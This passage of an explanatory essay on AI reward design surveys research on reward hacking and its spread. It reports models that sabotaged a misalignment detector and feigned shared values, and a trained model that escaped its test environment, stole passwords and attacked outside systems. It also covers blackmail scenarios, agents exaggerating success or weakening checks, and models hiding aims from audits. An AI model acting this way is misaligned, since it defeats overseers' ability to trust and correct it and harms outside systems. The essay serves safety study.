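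Two earlier experiments offer indirect evidence that this would help. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of language models could recognise faults missed by the rubric in medical answers. In Zhao and colleagues' security tests, an agent that picked the likely risks itself did almost as well as one given the actual type of risk.

Neither experiment asked a model to draft a reward function. A direct test would remove known requirements from real specifications and count how many a model restores and how many irrelevant ones it adds. If the model restores a requirement, the designer still has to find a way to measure it and check that the measurement doesn't create a new loophole.

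### What training produces

A swarm returns the best-scoring design it has found. Reinforcement learning instead returns a policy, which the reward helped to shape but which need not contain the reward or any aim of increasing it. Alex Turner, who also worked on attainable utility preservation, argued in a 2022 essay that "reward is not the optimization target" of a trained system. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

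1. A reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the training strengthens the robot's tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up.
2. A robot would come to pursue the button press itself only if it had already acted for the sake of the button press and training had strengthened that motive.
3. Early in training, the robot has no concept of the button. By the time it does, it already has other aims, and pressing the button itself would not serve them.

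Turner also rejects the argument that selecting systems for high reward must produce systems that want reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim.

If Turner is right, the comparison with a swarm is weaker for two reasons. A trained system may behave better than its reward requires, because it never tried the trick that would have scored higher. It may also keep doing something that no longer scores well.

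The most detailed reply in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of the essay, describes a program that repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which usually gives a reward. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever. If the experimenter swaps the levers after training, the network keeps pulling the left one, as Turner's argument predicts. But a network that receives a record of its past rewards can learn to switch levers after a few failures, with no further training.

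A small calculation shows why training favours the second network. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, and the levers swap about once in 1,000 turns. A failure is nine times as likely if the levers have swapped. After a long run of rewards, the odds of a swap are roughly 9³/1,000, or 0.7 to 1, after three failures in a row and 9⁴/1,000, or 6.6 to 1, after four. The policy that collects the most reward therefore changes levers after the fourth failure. A training method with no model of the levers can produce a policy that tracks where the reward is.

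Another reply is that some AI systems search for high scores while they are running. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws several answers from a language model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest, much as a swarm returns its best design. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, compares possible moves by how likely they are to lead to a win. Turner had limited his argument to methods that adjust a policy directly and don't plan ahead.

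He has since accepted that language models weaken his third step. They are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts, so that stage can strengthen reasoning about reward from the beginning. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the measure of success used in training from the state of the world that an agent acts to bring about, which helps to separate the positions. The two can coincide, but the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that they will.

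Højmark and colleagues tried to measure how closely they coincide. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents about what its grader and another authority, such as the user, preferred. In one version the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while the user preferred ordinary loops. In the other version the preferences were reversed. The measure is

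grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second

If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the user instead has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap near zero. Comparing the two copies also cancels out any general increase in comprehensions from reading about them.

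Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities stayed small. Training gpt-oss-120b to reward hack raised its average gap from 33 to 86 points. Kimi K2.5 changed far less.

These findings count against treating a trained language model as a mere bundle of habits, because its behaviour changed with its beliefs about the grader. They don't refute Turner's central claim. A model may follow the grader because it values approval or because approval helps it achieve something else, and the gap is consistent with either motive. Both motives cause the same problem for a designer, because the model follows the score when the score conflicts with what she wants.

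### How far a fault spreads

If an engineering search produces a faulty design, such as an amplifier that rings, every product that uses the design has the same fault. The fault doesn't carry over to new designs, because each new search starts afresh. Training, by contrast, changes a system that will go on to do other tasks.

Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied this kind of spread in November 2025. They took a model that had only learned to predict text, gave it information about ways to cheat, and trained it on real programming tasks that Anthropic uses to train its models. The model learned to cheat, as expected, and at the same point in training it began to behave harmfully in unrelated situations. This spread from a narrow fault in training to wider harmful behaviour is called *emergent misalignment*.

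Mowshowitz (2025), in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, reviews the study and the reactions to it. The model cooperated with people who had malicious aims and pretended to share its developers' values. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misalignment. A developer who asks such a model to criticise a reward function could therefore get a review that fails to point out the gaps.

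Several remedies had different effects:

- Training on human feedback about ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.
- Removing examples of cheating from the training data did not help.
- Closing the loopholes did. When cheating worked in only half the cases, the harm was also roughly halved.
- Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*, removed most of the misalignment even though the model still cheated.

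The researchers tried five additions to the instructions. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that strict warnings against cheating made the models' behaviour worse. A likely explanation is that models learn to defy their instructions when they cheat after a warning, but not when they cheat with permission.

In a language model, the objective alone doesn't determine the side effects, because two training runs could teach the same cheating and still produce systems that behave very differently elsewhere. This has no parallel in a swarm, where two runs with the same costs and the same random numbers return the same amplifier, whatever comments the engineer has written above the cost function.

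Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main results on an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which the model could pass by ending its program before the tests ran or by copying in the expected answers. They then scored the model on ten measures of misbehaviour. In one scenario, it could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would monitor it.

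The five runs without a remedy scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. Misalignment rose in these runs as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Models trained with permission to cheat scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny also tried to convey the permission in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as useful to developers. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended that view in debate. But in four training runs that then taught it to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than in any of the five runs without the documents. There are 126 ways to choose four runs from nine, so the probability that these four would be the worst by chance is 1/126, or 0.8%. The model's stated opinion of cheating was therefore a poor predictor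 of how learning to cheat would affect it.

Not all the evidence supports inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, in which Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit on the models they tested.

Some remedies may also hide the fault. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. But when a prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembled the insecure code, the rate was 25.0%. With insecure code making up only 20% of the mixture, the rate was 22.3%.

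Inoculation prompting left a similar weakness. Instructions that resembled the original permission could trigger misaligned answers, even when they meant the opposite. The models in these experiments learned by imitating examples, not through reinforcement learning, and the effect was smaller when the examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning. The results may therefore overstate the problem for the kind of training Anthropic uses.

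People disagreed about what the Anthropic study means for future systems. A member of OpenAI's red team, which tests models by attacking them, took it as good news because the link between cheating and malicious behaviour could be avoided. Oliver Habryka replied that a developer can't tell a model that cheating is fine on a task where the result matters. The OpenAI tester expected such tasks to have other checks. Habryka answered that many failures are hard to verify in practice, including those in which the model fools its operators. One of Mowshowitz's readers suggested that a model willing to sabotage the study might also have done so in ways that nobody noticed.

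A larger study suggests that the spread can be narrower. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained one of Anthropic's large models on 80 programming and other tasks that they knew to be open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the trained model escaped from its test environment, stole passwords and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. Yet the trained model behaved well when there was no clear grader, and the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research.

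Here the model seems to have carried over a tendency to do almost anything for a high score. This is closer to how a swarm optimiser behaves than the general malice in the earlier study was, but a swarm optimiser can only choose transistor sizes. Qi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with loopholes, so the result shows what cheating in training can cause, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

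### Checking before release

An engineer can simulate an amplifier thousands of times before anyone makes one. The finished amplifier also can't change the specification or behave better because she is testing it, whereas an AI system may be able to do both. Krakovna and colleagues describe a hypothetical traffic system that has to satisfy drivers. It can give them useful directions or nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Both earn a high reward, but the second changes the preferences the system is supposed to serve.

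An agent with network access can cause harm even during a test. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still under evaluation. Testing such an agent requires the same precautions as releasing it, including limits on what it can access and a person who can stop it.

The comparison with engineering favours AI in some respects. Thompson's tone detector shows that tests on real hardware can miss a dependence on temperature, and a manufacturer can't easily change chips it has sold. OpenAI, by contrast, restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day. Restoring an old model stops further harm, but it doesn't undo the effects of bad advice people have already followed or return stolen data.

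Staged release, in which a developer gives a system to a few users before the rest, can recover part of the engineer's advantage. Suppose that a trial of n sessions produces no serious incident. By the 3/n rule used for simulated circuits, the true rate is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence. If the next stage has k times as many sessions, the expected number of incidents is at most about

(3/n) × kn = 3k

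A developer who goes from 1,000 sessions to a million in one step should therefore be prepared for up to 3,000 incidents. If the developer instead doubles the number of sessions each time, they should be prepared for up to six incidents in the next stage, and can stop when the first appears. Ten doublings are enough to reach a million sessions.

The calculation works only if someone looks for the right kind of incident. OpenAI's user trial of GPT-4o, for example, was not designed to detect flattery. Researchers can search records of real use for faults that nobody listed before release. Rogero cites a review by Transluce, an AI research organisation, which searched real programming sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce judged nearly 2% of the sessions to be severe cases.

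Sessions in the next stage must also resemble those in the trial. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a model trained partly on poisonous fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. If one session in 10,000 contained such a cue, the overall rate of misaligned answers would be about one in 115,000. A trial of 1,000 sessions would then have less than a 1% chance of revealing the fault. Tests that imitate the training data are more likely to find it.

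A trial is least informative when the system can recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it expects a grader to reward it may behave differently once it thinks nobody is grading it. Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that their model was misaligned. A January 2026 post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* is more encouraging. It reports that an audit before release can catch an overt saboteur, but a model that hides its aims is harder to catch. Tests that examine a model's internal workings might help, since they don't rely on its behaviour alone.

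Some harms appear only at full scale. For instance, a trial of a new feed-ranking system on 1% of users shows little about how people will write once everyone has learned what the system promotes.
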